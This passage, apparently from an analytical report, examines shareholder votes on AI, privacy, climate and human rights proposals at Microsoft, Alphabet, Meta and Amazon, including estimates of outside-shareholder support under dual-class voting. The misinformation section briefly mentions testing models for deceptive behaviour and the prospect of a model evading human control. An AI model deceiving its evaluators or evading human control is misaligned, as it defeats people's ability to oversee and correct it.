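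On 1 July, 59 dissatisfied shareholders with more than $80 million in Microsoft shares filed the due diligence proposal, according to their leaflet *MICROSOFT HAS A DUE DILIGENCE PROBLEM*. On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, obtained through broad or mass surveillance.

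Microsoft then began a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft told its staff that it had disabled some services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The review was still under way but had already found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report.

Both sides campaigned before the December vote. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), urged shareholders to reject the proposal. ADL (2025) called the proposal politically motivated and aligned with the movement to boycott Israel, and argued that it would stigmatise lawful business and expose Microsoft to financial and legal risk. Ekō, an advocacy group, supported the proposal and took the result as a sign of growing concern about Microsoft's contracts with the Israeli military. Jewish investors were divided, and members of a group called the Jewish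 Investor Network later co-filed the 2026 version.

On 5 November Microsoft told employees about a new channel for reporting concerns over how customers use its technology, and about stronger checks before it signs certain contracts. It filed the message with the SEC the same day as *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025), because the subject overlapped with the proposal. The vote probably affected at least the timing of that disclosure. Employee protests and press coverage were also pushing Microsoft toward these changes, so it's hard to tell how much the proposal contributed to them.

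#### What the second review could establish

Microsoft published the outcome in June 2026 in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which reported that Covington had found evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had told the ministry that it was disabling specified subscriptions, and had given it a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service. According to press reports that Microsoft cites, the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud provider.

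Microsoft treats customers' data as private, so the company and Covington reviewed only Microsoft's own business records and nothing the ministry had stored. Those records can show that a customer rented a lot of storage in a particular place, but not whether the files were recordings of phone calls or how soldiers used them. Microsoft therefore wrote only that the evidence supported "elements" of The Guardian's reporting.

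The company promised changes in five areas. It would improve how it reviews national security contracts before signing them, re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and periodically reconsider how its policies apply as circumstances change. It would also give employees more guidance on acceptable use and better ways to raise concerns, which they can now do anonymously.

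The filers called this response inadequate in a notice to other shareholders, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). They objected that Microsoft had not explained its methodology or specific findings, including whether the military had used surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza. They also complained that it had taken no responsibility for harm, offered no remedy and set no deadlines.

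Microsoft did describe its basic method, and it could not settle the question about targets because it chose not to open the customer's files. But the filers are right that the summary gives little detail. It has no figures for the amount of storage involved and almost no dates for future steps, except that employee training in the 2027 financial year will cover the new reporting channel. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) noted that the summary also left out the departures of the head of Microsoft's Israeli business and several other managers, which followed what local media described as ethics violations.

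The filers also doubt that employees will feel free to use the new channel. They note that in 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests over Gaza, and argue that the firings appear retaliatory and may discourage people from reporting harm internally. Microsoft says its confidentiality and non-retaliation policies apply to anyone who reports a concern.

Neither side has solved the practical problem behind these complaints, which is how Microsoft can notice misuse if it won't read customers' files. It needs other methods, such as watching for unusual patterns of purchases, asking questions before a contract or heeding warnings from its own engineers. In the surveillance case, journalists noticed before Microsoft did. A report on how well these methods work, which is roughly what the filers want, could help investors judge whether Microsoft would catch the next case itself.

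#### The second filing

In 2026 the filers submitted another proposal on the same subject, asking for a report on how effectively Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customer misuse of its AI and cloud services that violates human rights or the laws of war. They also raised domestic concerns, including reports that American immigration authorities rely on Microsoft's cloud for a crackdown (IPJC, 2026). Microsoft has said it does not believe the authorities use its cloud for mass surveillance.

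The filers' text is sometimes less precise than Microsoft's account. The filers write that Microsoft "confirmed" The Guardian's claims in June 2026 and ended one contract as a result. Microsoft had announced the evidence and disabled the services nine months earlier. It has said only that it found support for parts of the report.

The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, is the lead filer for its Eastern American Area. Together with 55 other shareholders, it represents more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, nearly four times the previous year's $80 million. The number of filers fell slightly while the average holding rose from about $1.4 million to more than $5 million, so larger investors have evidently joined.

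The filers' own votes will still make almost no difference. Microsoft was worth about $3.3 trillion according to Boardroom Alpha, so $300 million is less than 0.01% of the company. By the same valuation, the shares that supported the proposal in 2025 were worth around $590 billion. The rise in filers' holdings shows that larger investors are willing to file the proposal, but it does not help predict the result.

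### Two proposals missing from the 2025 ballot

Microsoft left two other shareholder proposals off its 2025 ballot, and one of the omissions caused a public argument. The omission of Chris Mueller's proposal was less contentious. SEC staff wrote on 30 September that Microsoft had some basis for excluding it, because Mueller had not met the rule's share-ownership requirement.

The second proposal came from John Chevedden, a private investor who files many proposals on corporate governance. He wanted Microsoft to appoint an independent chairman instead of letting Nadella be both chairman and chief executive. On 1 August, Microsoft asked the SEC's staff to agree that it could leave the proposal out of its proxy statement because the proposal had arrived late. The staff had not replied when the federal government shut down on 1 October. On 21 October, Microsoft withdrew its request and published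 the proxy statement without the proposal.

Chevedden objected that Microsoft had broken a long-standing convention, telling Bloomberg Government, "It's kind of an unwritten rule that you don't do that" (*Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan*). In a notice to fellow shareholders, Chevedden (2025) blamed Sandra Peterson, who chaired the board's governance committee, and urged them to vote against her re-election.

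Microsoft replied in a 31 October filing that it had no record of the earlier submission Chevedden described, and that he had supplied no verifiable proof of it. It added that SEC staff had consistently sided with companies over late proposals and that the no-action process was informal. These are reasonable legal points, but Microsoft decided a dispute to which it was a party, and no neutral official ruled on whether the proposal was late.

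Shareholders still gave Peterson 96.78% of their votes, compared with 93.46% for Nadella and 91.53% for Hugh Johnston, who had the lowest support of any director.

### The ballot for 8 December 2026

The exclusion only delayed the question of who should chair the board. Proposal 7 at the 2026 meeting, filed by the New York State Common Retirement Fund, would separate the roles of chairman and chief executive. The pension fund argues that combining them weakens the board's oversight. The board answers that Nadella's knowledge of the business makes him the best director to lead the board (Reed, 2026, *Satya Nadella Holds Microsoft Ceo Role With Chairman Since June 2021*). Microsoft had a separate chairman, John Thompson, from 2014 until Nadella took over the role in 2021.

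The proposal could affect AI oversight more than many AI proposals, even though AI is not its subject. Nadella directs Microsoft's AI strategy and also chairs the board that is supposed to check it. Peterson, as lead independent director, coordinates the annual review of Nadella's performance. Chevedden argued in the excluded 2025 proposal, which appears in PRI's *Independent Board Chairman at MICROSOFT CORPORATION*, that a lead director is a poor substitute for a separate chairman, because someone who is both CEO and chairman can ignore the lead director's advice.

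The due diligence request is Proposal 5, and another human rights proposal is also on the ballot. In a release that Targeted News Service carried on 5 December, ADL and JLens described two of the proposals as related to Israel and welcomed the fact that ISS and Glass Lewis had both advised against them. The shareholder proposals at the meeting therefore include:

| 2026 proposal | Filer | Position before the vote |
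|---|---|---|
| Proposal 5: human rights due diligence | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and 55 others | 26.34% in 2025; ISS and Glass Lewis now both opposed |
| A second human rights reporting proposal | Not named in the ADL release | ISS and Glass Lewis opposed |
| Proposal 7: independent chair | New York State Common Retirement Fund | Board opposed |

The change at ISS is a serious setback for the due diligence proposal, which won about a quarter of the votes in 2025 with ISS's support. If the proposal's vote share now falls sharply, ISS's recommendation may have influenced many votes. Microsoft's June summary and promised reforms complicate the comparison, since some investors may have decided independently of ISS that the company had done enough.

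Shareholders had not yet voted in early December 2026. The meeting is on 8 December, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page (2026), and the company must report the count by 14 December. Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that the company has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through that year. Under the present thresholds, the due diligence proposal needs at least 15% of the vote this time for its filers to be sure they can resubmit it.

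## Alphabet and Meta: AI proposals at companies their founders control

In June 2026 Alphabet's shareholders voted on nearly the same request about AI training data that Microsoft's shareholders had rejected six months earlier. It won 13.4% of the vote at Microsoft, where outside investors decided the result, and 12.2% at Alphabet, where holders of shares with ten votes each probably cast more than three-quarters of the votes against. Most of those shares belong to Alphabet's two founders. Support among Alphabet's other shareholders was much higher, between 31% and 38%, depending on who is counted as an insider.

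### Who holds the votes

The founders' extra votes come from a dual-class share structure:

| Company and class | Votes per share | Main holders | Share of all votes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet Class A (ticker GOOGL) | 1 | Public investors, including index funds | 41.1% |
| Alphabet Class B (not listed) | 10 | Larry Page, Sergey Brin and a few others | 58.9% |
| Alphabet Class C (ticker GOOG) | 0 | Public investors and employees | None |
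| Meta Class A | 1 | Public investors, including index funds | About 39% |
| Meta Class B (not listed) | 10 | Mark Zuckerberg, who owns nearly all of it | About 61% |

Page holds 27.4% of Alphabet's votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, held 60.8% of its votes at the time of the 2026 meeting, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). At both companies the founders own less than 20% of the economic value.

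Zuckerberg can settle any ordinary vote at Meta alone, but Page and Brin can do so at Alphabet only together. With the same turnout as in 2026, a proposal that Brin backed and Page opposed would have needed about 65% of the votes outside Class B to pass. If Page had backed it and Brin had opposed it, it would have needed about 57%. Nothing suggests that the two have split on an AI proposal, but an investor who wanted to change Alphabet's conduct would need to persuade only one of them if most other shareholders agreed.

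Index funds have even less say at Alphabet than the founders' majority implies, because many of the shares they hold carry no votes. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 buys both of Alphabet's listed classes, Class A and the non-voting Class C. In April 2026 there were 5.82 billion Class A shares and 5.46 billion Class C shares. If a fund holds the two in those proportions, nearly half its Alphabet shares have no vote.

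If the three largest index managers held a fifth of Alphabet's Class A shares, they would have about 1,165 million votes, or 8% of the company's total, whereas a fifth of Microsoft's shares carries a fifth of the votes. Alphabet lists BlackRock with 2.5% of the votes. It mentions Vanguard only in a footnote, because Vanguard reorganised in January 2026 and its subsidiaries now report their holdings separately. Vanguard's last combined figures would give it about 3.5%. Both managers' figures come from filings made in February 2024, so they are only a rough guide to what either held at the meeting.

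The founders' voting control doesn't weaken much over time either. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, and shareholders approved another 200 million of them for this in June 2026. Each new share slightly reduces the founders' portion of Alphabet's profits but not their voting power, which falls only if they sell Class B shares or convert them into Class A.

### Taking out the founders' votes

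Neither company publishes its results by share class, so outside investors' votes can only be estimated. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an article on the filings-data site sec-api.io, estimates them for every item on Alphabet's ballot, starting from the vote totals the company reported to the SEC on 11 June.

Shareholders cast 1,511 million votes for the proposal on AI data use, out of 12,370 million votes for, against or abstaining. That gives the certified result:

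1,511 ÷ 12,370 = 12.2%

Glass Lewis reports 12.3% because it leaves out abstentions. The 836 million Class B shares carry 8,358 million votes. If their holders cast every one of these against the proposal, as the board advised, subtracting them leaves about 4,013 million votes from everybody else. All the votes in favour must have come from this group:

1,511 ÷ 4,013 = about 38%

The same numbers show the most support any proposal could have won while Class B opposed it. If all 4,013 million outside votes had been in favour, certified support would have been 4,013 ÷ 12,370, or about 32%. Even with full turnout and every Class A share voted in favour, support would have reached only 41%.

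The 38% figure depends on the assumption that holders voted every Class B share with the board. The sec-api.io article calls this method conservative, but for a shareholder proposal it gives the highest estimate of outside support that the vote totals allow. If some Class B holders did not vote or backed the proposal, more of the opposition came from ordinary investors and their support was lower. People other than Alphabet's directors and executives own about 65 million Class B shares, with about 654 million votes, and it is uncertain how they voted. Removing only the directors' and executives' votes gives outside support of 32%, and removing only Page's and Brin's gives 31%.

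The estimate is firmer at Meta because one person, Mark Zuckerberg, owns nearly all of the Class B shares. *Meta AGM Results*, a corporate governance newsletter post by corpgov, subtracts his 3,419 million votes from the side the board favoured on each item. By that method, support for the data proposal was 32.9%, compared with the certified 10.2%. The most support a proposal could get without Zuckerberg's votes was about 31%, slightly lower than the equivalent limit at Alphabet.

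The three largest index managers strongly affect these estimates but have very little effect on the outcome. With a fifth of the Class A shares, they would have cast about 29% of the outside votes on Alphabet's data proposal but only 9% of all votes.

### AI proposals from 2024 to 2026

Both boards opposed every shareholder proposal on their 2026 ballots, and all of them failed. Ten of the twenty concerned AI directly, or data, energy use and human rights at companies whose AI work affects them:

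| 2026 proposal | Certified support | Outside support (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: annual report on improper use of outside data in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: independent assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet: how it will meet climate goals as AI uses more energy | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet: data privacy and government misuse of its services | 6.0% | 18.5% |
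| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta: annual report on improper use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: how it will meet climate goals as AI uses more energy | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Meta: data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: human rights checks on content moderation | 4.2% | 13.6% |

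The Alphabet estimates are the sec-api.io article's and remove all of Class B. The Meta estimates are corpgov's.

#### Training data

The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group behind the 2024 proposal on training data at Microsoft, filed the request at both companies. At Alphabet, it cited an Irish inquiry into one of the company's AI models and a settlement over tracking people who browsed in private mode. At Meta, it cited a €1.2 billion European privacy fine and a policy that lets the company develop AI with a wide range of personal data.

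Alphabet's board replied that the company keeps an auditable record of where the data for its AI models comes from, and that website publishers can opt out of having their pages used to train Google's AI. Meta's board was more specific, telling shareholders in the company's 2026 proxy statement that its training data includes public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with Meta's AI. Private messages are excluded unless someone in the chat shares them with the AI. Neither board gave figures on how well its safeguards work, although the filer had asked how the companies measured this.

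Outside support of 33% to 38% is far above the 13% that the data proposal won at Microsoft in 2025, and close to the 36% it won there in 2024. Investors may think the subject matters more at Alphabet and Meta, which make most of their money from advertising, hold personal data on billions of people and have paid to settle privacy cases. But a few large holders or a proxy adviser could equally have taken a different view of Microsoft, and we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right. Support hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, going from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, by Glass Lewis's count.

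#### Misinformation

Arjuna Capital, which had asked Microsoft about misinformation made with generative AI, filed similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2024. Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian firm, asked Alphabet's board in 2026 to hire a third party to assess what more the company could do about false information. Vancity cited tests by NewsGuard, a firm that rates news sources, in which Google's Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time. It also listed lawsuits over statements generated by Google's AI about people and businesses.

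The board gave its most detailed answer of the season to this proposal. It described more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which staff tried to provoke harmful output, and SynthID, a tool that puts hidden watermarks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Vancity had asked for an outsider's judgement of whether such measures are enough, which a list from the company doesn't provide. The board also named independent evaluators that Google works with, including Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

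That mention is about as close as either ballot came to addressing the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. As at Microsoft, no filer asked how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, or what it would do if a model began to evade human control.

#### Energy, climate and water

In *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, Raimonde (2026) describes a joint campaign by As You Sow, Trillium Asset Management and two religious investors to get Alphabet, Meta and Amazon to explain how they would keep their climate promises while AI and data centres use more and more electricity. Trillium's fund led the filing at Alphabet, which has promised to halve its emissions from their 2019 level by 2030, although they had risen 51% above that level by 2024.

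Both boards answered that they already publish detailed environmental reports. Alphabet's board conceded that growing AI demand and slow deployment of clean power had made its forecasts uncertain. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Raimonde that a board contradicts itself when it commits to net zero while building plants that create a climate problem, and that this is poor governance. Alphabet's admission of uncertainty weakens that criticism a little, but the filers had asked about contingency plans, and the board didn't explain how the company would make up the difference.

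Kelly Poole of As You Sow said the percentage of votes in favor mattered less than the chance to signal concern and inform other investors. Filers have an obvious reason to say this after years of falling support, but signaling concern and informing investors are also the only realistic aims at a company where support cannot exceed 32%.

Inspire Investing's proposal on water at Alphabet did much worse. Inspire worded its request in terms of efficiency, cost and shareholder value, and criticised "activist-driven" approaches to the environment. The proposal won only 1.5% of the votes, a fifth of what Trillium's climate proposal won. The table in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* shows that only the AI proposals on data use and misinformation beat the climate proposal, although the paper's closing summary says those on water and oversight did too.

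#### Privacy, human rights and advertising

Zevin Asset Management led a proposal on how governments and other customers might use Google's services for surveillance, censorship or targeting. Investors have also raised this concern in a letter to the company. One of the proposal's examples was Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Zevin said Google had accepted limits in that contract on its ability to restrict how the government uses the service. The board pointed to Google's published counts of government requests for data, but these provide little information about how governments use the cloud services they rent, which was Zevin's main worry.

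At Meta, Azzad Asset Management asked for a report on whether the company's human rights checks prevent harmful content moderation in conflict zones, particularly Gaza. The request concerned Meta's platforms more than its AI models. Meta's board replied that it had already commissioned an outside assessment of its conduct during the 2021 conflict and had published updates on the recommendations, the last in December 2025. Outside support was about 14%, roughly half what the comparable proposal won at Microsoft. Azzad had no recent admission like Microsoft's to cite, and Meta's board could cite the earlier assessment.

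Filers had raised other subjects in previous years. Glass Lewis lists deepfakes, discrimination by generative AI and the human rights effects of AI-driven advertising among the topics of proposals at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon between 2024 and 2026. Meta's 2025 ballot included proposals on deepfakes, AI data oversight and greenhouse gas emissions, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy Filing summary*.

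Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. At least part of the decline reflects a change in what filers asked for rather than a loss of interest. Support for the data proposals, which filers resubmitted in nearly the same words, held steady between 2025 and 2026, but new proposals such as the one on water won almost no support and pulled the average down. The larger fall, between 2024 and 2025, is harder to explain this way because few proposals are directly comparable.

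### Alphabet's new risk committee

In October 2025, Alphabet's board set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The audit committee had previously overseen many of these risks. Neither committee's published duties mention AI.

A Canadian investor group, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education, objected to this on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It wanted the board to add AI and its effects on human rights to the audit committee's charter, which sets out the committee's duties. According to the filers, Alphabet had used the October reorganisation to remove civil and human rights from the committees' charters, five years after adding them. They named Microsoft and Cisco among the companies that assign oversight of AI to a particular committee.

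The board didn't dispute the deletion in its reply. It argued that AI affects so many parts of the business that the whole board should oversee it, with the new committee handling AI risks "as needed", and that broad charters let committees adapt when new risks appear. That is a reasonable point, since a list of specific duties can quickly become outdated. But broad wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether any committee has ever discussed a particular risk. The new committee existed for roughly three months of 2025 and met once in that time, and Alphabet has not published what it discussed.

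The filers wrote this proposal after the committee was created, since they complained about the October changes in its text. The dates therefore don't support the sec-api.io article's claim that the proposal prompted the company to act before the vote. General investor pressure may have encouraged the board to create the committee, but this proposal was a response to the committee.

Adopting the proposal would also have changed less than either side implied. The audit committee and the risk committee have the same three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, and Ferguson chairs both. The directors who would have gained a formal duty to oversee AI therefore already sit on the committee that handles it. The practical gain would have been a written commitment that investors could hold the directors to.

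The proposal received 3.7% of the vote. Support among outside shareholders was about 11.5%, less than a third of their support for the data-use proposal. Glass Lewis suggests that investors don't like to override a board's choice of structure unless the filer has found a clear problem, and that they may worry about overloading audit committees. The worry about workload is reasonable for an audit committee that met thirteen times in 2025, although moving AI to the risk committee gives the work to the same three people.

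Meta also reorganised its committees in 2025. Its audit and privacy committee oversees whether products comply with the law, including in AI development, and meets management regularly about AI and its use of data. A second committee covers strategic risks. These written duties are more specific than those of Alphabet's committees. At both companies, though, the founders' votes elected the directors who sit on these committees.

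### Proposals to change the voting system

At both companies, the proposal with the most support concerned the founders' control. NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan asked each board to move to one vote per share, over seven years or another period it could justify. Certified support was 31.2% at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta. Both results were close to the most a proposal could get without the founders' votes, so most outside investors who voted were in favour.

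The outside estimates are 95.9% at Alphabet, excluding all Class B votes, and 85.2% at Meta, excluding only Zuckerberg's votes. Excluding only Page's and Brin's votes at Alphabet gives 79%, slightly below Meta's figure, so the 95.9% estimate doesn't show that Alphabet's investors dislike the arrangement more.

Support for equal voting at Alphabet has barely changed in years. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) gives 3,943 million votes for the proposal and 8,867 million against, or about 31% in favor, and the figure was about the same in 2025. Nearly all the votes the founders don't control already go to the proposal, so its share has little room to rise even if investors come to feel more strongly about it.

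Alphabet's board argues that its unequal voting structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets it make large, risky investments, such as those in AI. Meta's board makes a similar case and cites unnamed studies showing that unequal votes do not hold back performance. NorthStar replies that the lack of accountability at Meta has contributed to fines, privacy failures and sharp falls in the share price.

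Both arguments apply to AI safety. A founder with secure control could delay a profitable model that seemed dangerous, and impatient investors could not force its release. The same founder could also release the model even if every other shareholder objected. Dual-class shares make the outcome depend on the judgement of one or two people, so they reassure only investors who trust that judgement more than the market's.

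#### Publishing results by class

The treasurer of Illinois and a Schroders fund asked Meta to publish its voting results separately for each class of shares, starting in 2027. This would replace estimates of support among outside shareholders with an official count. Meta's board answered that shareholders can already see who owns the shares, and that few companies with several share classes publish such results.

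Investors can estimate outside support from ownership figures, but those figures don't show how each holder voted. Outside support for Alphabet's data proposal, for example, could be 31% or 38%. An official count would give investors less new information at Meta, where Zuckerberg owns almost all of Class B, but it would still prevent a dispute between the company and its critics over methods, at almost no cost.

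The proposal won 20.1%, up from 17.1% for an earlier version recorded in PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. Outside support in 2026 was 64.7% according to corpgov, but Glass Lewis describes it as near-majority. They may be using different denominators, because support would be about 45% if it were measured against all outside votes, including those not cast.

#### Electing directors

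Investors who cannot pass a proposal can vote against directors, but founders' votes decide those elections too. John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor, was re-elected to Meta's board in 2026 with 82.7% of the vote, but would have had 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. The likely reason for the low support among other shareholders is that Elkann had missed more than a quarter of the year's meetings.

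Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, who also leads the committee that evaluates shareholder proposals, won 85% of all votes. The sec-api.io article estimates his support at about 54% without Class B shares. This is the lowest possible figure for outside support, because the article's method assumes that all Class B votes on directors were in favour.

### When founders' votes keep a proposal off the next ballot

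Rule 14a-8's thresholds for resubmitting a proposal count the founders' votes like any others. If the founders vote everything against, a proposal at Alphabet or Meta needs about three times as much outside support as the rule appears to require:

| Votes in the past five years | Support the rule requires | Outside support needed at Alphabet | Outside support needed at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | About 16% | About 16% |
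| Two | 15% | About 47% | About 48% |
| Three or more | 25% | About 78% | About 80% |

These figures use the turnout on the 2026 data proposals and the earlier assumptions about founders' votes. By this calculation, a proposal can win two-fifths of the outside votes and still lose the right to be resubmitted after its second vote.

The data proposals at both companies have each had at least two votes, and their latest results of 12.3% and 10.2% are below the 15% threshold. Alphabet and Meta could therefore refuse new proposals on substantially the same subject until the middle of 2029. The sec-api.io article concludes that Alphabet's data proposal can return in 2027, but it mistakenly applies the 15% threshold only after three votes instead of two. Without the founders' votes, both data proposals would clear even the 25% threshold.

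Trillium's climate proposal at Alphabet is in the same position. It won 8.2% in 2025 and 7.3% in 2026, but its outside support of about 23% would have been enough to qualify for resubmission after two votes. Vancity's 9.3% on misinformation would be enough after a first vote but not after a second, so its eligibility may depend on whether Arjuna's 2024 proposal counts as the same subject. The AI oversight proposal missed the lowest threshold and would have needed a third more outside support to reach it.

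The request for separate results at Meta won 20.1% of the vote, which is enough to resubmit a proposal after two votes but not after three. The earlier version asked for the change to begin with the 2025 meeting, which suggests that shareholders first voted on it in 2024. If so, 2026 was the third vote, and Meta may now exclude the proposal even though it won nearly two-thirds of the outside votes.

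Proposals for equal voting won enough support to be resubmitted at both companies, but only narrowly at Meta, where the proposal received 26.5% and needed 25%. A manager with 8% of Meta's Class A shares has about 175 million votes, and could push the proposal below the threshold by switching its votes from for to against.

Large index managers could save a proposal from exclusion in the same way. If the three largest held a fifth of Alphabet's Class A shares and all opposed the data proposal in 2026, switching their votes would have raised its certified result from about 12% to nearly 22%. It would still have failed, but Alphabet could not have cited a low vote to exclude it next time.

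Alphabet and Meta might choose not to use their right to exclude proposals. Glass Lewis found that Alphabet gave notice of only one exclusion in each of the past two years, and that Meta gave notice of two in 2025 and none in 2026. Neither company could previously have excluded the data proposals for low support, because they had easily passed the 5% threshold after their first votes. Filers must submit proposals for the 2027 meetings in the second half of December 2026, and the companies' responses will show whether they intend to exclude them.

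## Amazon: AI oversight, data centres and proposals kept off the ballot

Every Amazon share carries one vote, so Jeff Bezos, the company's founder and executive chair, has no extra votes. In February 2026 he controlled 950 million of the 10.75 billion shares, or 8.8%, according to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026). Vanguard had 7.2% and BlackRock 5.9%, though those two figures come from filings made two years earlier.

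The founder's votes at Amazon lower the certified result by only a few percentage points, whereas the founders' votes at Alphabet and Meta cut it to about a third of the support among outside shareholders. In 2025, a proposal on data centres at Amazon won 20.1% of the votes for and against, based on the counts in the company's *Form 8-K* (2025). ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors, put support at 23.2% after removing the founder's shares.

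Bezos could still decide a close vote. If the three largest index managers held a fifth of Amazon and all voted against the data centre proposal, switching their votes would have raised support to about 48%. If Bezos's votes, which presumably went against it, were also excluded, support would have been about 55%.

### AI proposals from 2024 to 2026

None of Amazon's AI-related proposals has come close to passing:

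| Meeting | Request | Filer | Certified support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Report on whether technology contracts contribute to human rights violations | American Baptist Home Mission Societies | 16.8% |
| 2025 | How Amazon will meet its climate goals as AI uses more energy | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | 20.1% |
| 2025 | Annual report on improper use of outside data in AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.8% |
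| 2025 | Outside assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks | AFL-CIO | 10.3% |
| 2026 | How Amazon will meet its climate goals as AI uses more energy | Brian Kariger and Mercy Investment Services | 18.4% |
| 2026 | Advisory council of workers and experts on AI | United for Respect | 0.001% |

The 2026 percentages come from Glass Lewis. The 2024 ballot also included requests for a board committee on AI and for a report on customers' use of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service.

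In 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, asked Amazon to hire an outsider to judge whether its existing board and committees could oversee the human rights risks of AI, and to publish the findings. This was a smaller request than a new committee. Amazon responded to this proposal and the one on data use by saying that it was already a leader in responsible AI and needed no changes, according to Profit's *Amazon shareholders reject all outside proposals at annual meeting*.

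That reply gave shareholders no way to check the claim, but they may have had another reason to trust the board. Its members included Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, and Daniel Huttenlocher, who heads MIT's college of computing. Their expertise makes it harder to persuade investors that the board is unequipped to deal with AI, though it doesn't show that anyone is responsible for catching a particular abuse, which was the AFL-CIO's concern.

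The National Legal and Policy Center's data proposal used the same central wording as its requests at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. It received 10.8% of the vote at Amazon, close to the result at Microsoft later that year and far below the outside support at Alphabet and Meta. That fits the idea that investors worry more about training data at advertising companies, but Microsoft's much higher result in 2024 counts against it.

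In 2026, the AFL-CIO's reserve fund also raised AI in a proposal to replace Bezos as chair with an independent director. Bezos had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company that could compete with Amazon or do business with it. The board answered that independent directors already review transactions with companies connected to board members. That review covers a contract between Amazon and Project Prometheus, but it is less clearly a safeguard when Bezos helps set an AI strategy at Amazon that might affect a competitor he runs.

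#### The worker council and its 0.001%

United for Respect (2026), a group that campaigns for retail workers, wanted Amazon to set up an independent council made up mainly of hourly warehouse and frontline staff, with worker advocates and outside experts. The council would review AI, robots and automated management across the company, including software used in hiring, scheduling, discipline and dismissal.

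The group argued that opaque systems could entrench bias and worsen staff turnover, which it said already cost shareholders about $8 billion a year. It also cited a 5.6% fall in the share price in February, when Amazon announced $200 billion of spending and cut 16,000 corporate jobs, as a sign that investors feared AI-driven restructuring. The evidence for this is thin, because the news report it cites was about spending far above analysts' estimates, and investors may simply have been reacting to that.

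According to Barchart, a financial data site, a warehouse worker presented the proposal from the floor of the online meeting, and Amazon opposed it. The proposal was not among the four shareholder proposals printed in the proxy statement, which matters more to the result than anything in its text. Large institutions usually vote early, on a form that lists only the printed items. The form normally lets management's representatives vote the shares as they see fit on anything else that comes up.

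If turnout matched the roughly 7.7 billion votes cast for or against a typical proposal in 2025, 0.001% would be about 77,000 votes, a believable number for the few shareholders who attended and voted online. Glass Lewis treats the result as evidence that investors hesitate to override boards on AI governance, but most investors never had the chance to mark a vote for the council. The proposal might also have done badly if it had been printed on the ballot, since it would have created a permanent body with formal oversight duties instead of a report. We can't estimate how badly from the 0.001% result.

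### Data centres and climate targets

Amazon has promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. It also aimed to match all the electricity it uses with renewable energy by 2030, and announced that it had done so in 2023. In the data centre proposal, shareholders ask how Amazon will keep these commitments while AI increases its demand for power. A group of Amazon employees led the filing in 2025. As You Sow, an advocacy group that represented one of the two filers in 2026, made the case to other shareholders that year in *Vote Yes* (2026).

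The filers doubted that matching would remain adequate. Amazon relies partly on renewable energy certificates, each of which represents a certain amount of renewable electricity generated. A company can buy certificates for solar power produced at noon in one region and count them against electricity its data centre uses at night in another, where a gas plant may be running. The filers wanted to know where and when the matching power would be produced, and whether Amazon's purchases would lead anyone to build new supply. They noted that utilities in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, were planning new gas plants to meet demand.

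Amazon's board said the company's reports already dealt with these concerns. It described more efficient chips and cooling, investments in more than 700 carbon-free energy projects, and plans for small nuclear reactors. The filers had objected that such reactors would deliver no power until the early 2030s, and the board didn't dispute this.

The board's main statistic was that Amazon's carbon intensity, its emissions relative to the size of its business, fell 4% in 2024 while the business grew 11%. Multiplying the two gives the change in total emissions:

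1.11 × 0.96 = 1.07

Total emissions therefore rose by about 6% or 7%. These efficiency gains are real, but net zero is a target for total emissions, and the board did not forecast when they would start to fall.

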